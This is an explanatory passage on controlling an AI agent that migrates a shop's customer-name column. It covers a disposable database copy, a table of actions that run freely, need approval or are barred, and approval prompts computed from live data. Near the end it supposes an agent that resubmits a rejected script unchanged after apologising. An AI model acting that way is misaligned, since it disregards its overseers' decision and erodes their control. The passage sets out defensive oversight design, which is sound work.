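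A database migration changes how a database stores its data. Suppose an online shop keeps each customer's name in one column, `full_name`, and wants an agent to replace it with `given_name` and `family_name`. The agent works on a disposable copy of the database filled with invented customers, and its login works only there. A separate deployment program holds the login for the live database, on a machine that the agent can't reach. The program runs only scripts that a person has approved, and editing a script cancels its approval.

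| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and write the migration script | Runs freely | It changes nothing in the live system |
| Run the script on the copy, reset the copy and try again | Runs freely | A mistake costs only time |
| Add the two columns to the live database and fill them | Needs approval | It changes live data, but the original names remain |
| Switch the shop to the new columns | Needs approval | Customers may see errors, but the shop can switch back |
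| Delete `full_name` | Needs separate approval two weeks later, after a test of the backup | It destroys the original data |
| Delete the database or its backups, create credentials, or change these rules | Barred | The task never requires it |

Until someone approves the deletion of `full_name`, the shop writes every new name in both forms, so that the old column stays up to date. The person makes three decisions instead of dozens. The design follows the advice in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) to match oversight to an action's impact and to prefer reversible actions. It also fits a survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Nobody has tested this design.

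Each approval prompt shows the name of the live database, the effect of the proposed action and how to reverse it. The deployment program calculates the effect from the live data, so the person approving the action doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

Suppose the agent assumes that every customer has two names. All the invented customers do, so the script passes its tests on the copy. But the approval prompt for the live database shows that 312 of 20,000 customers would have no family name, so a reviewer who reads it can reject the script. If the reviewer approves the script without reading the prompt, `full_name` still holds the original names, and someone can repair the new columns later. If the reviewer rejects the script and the agent apologises but submits it again unchanged, the next prompt will show the same 312 customers, and the live data will still be intact.
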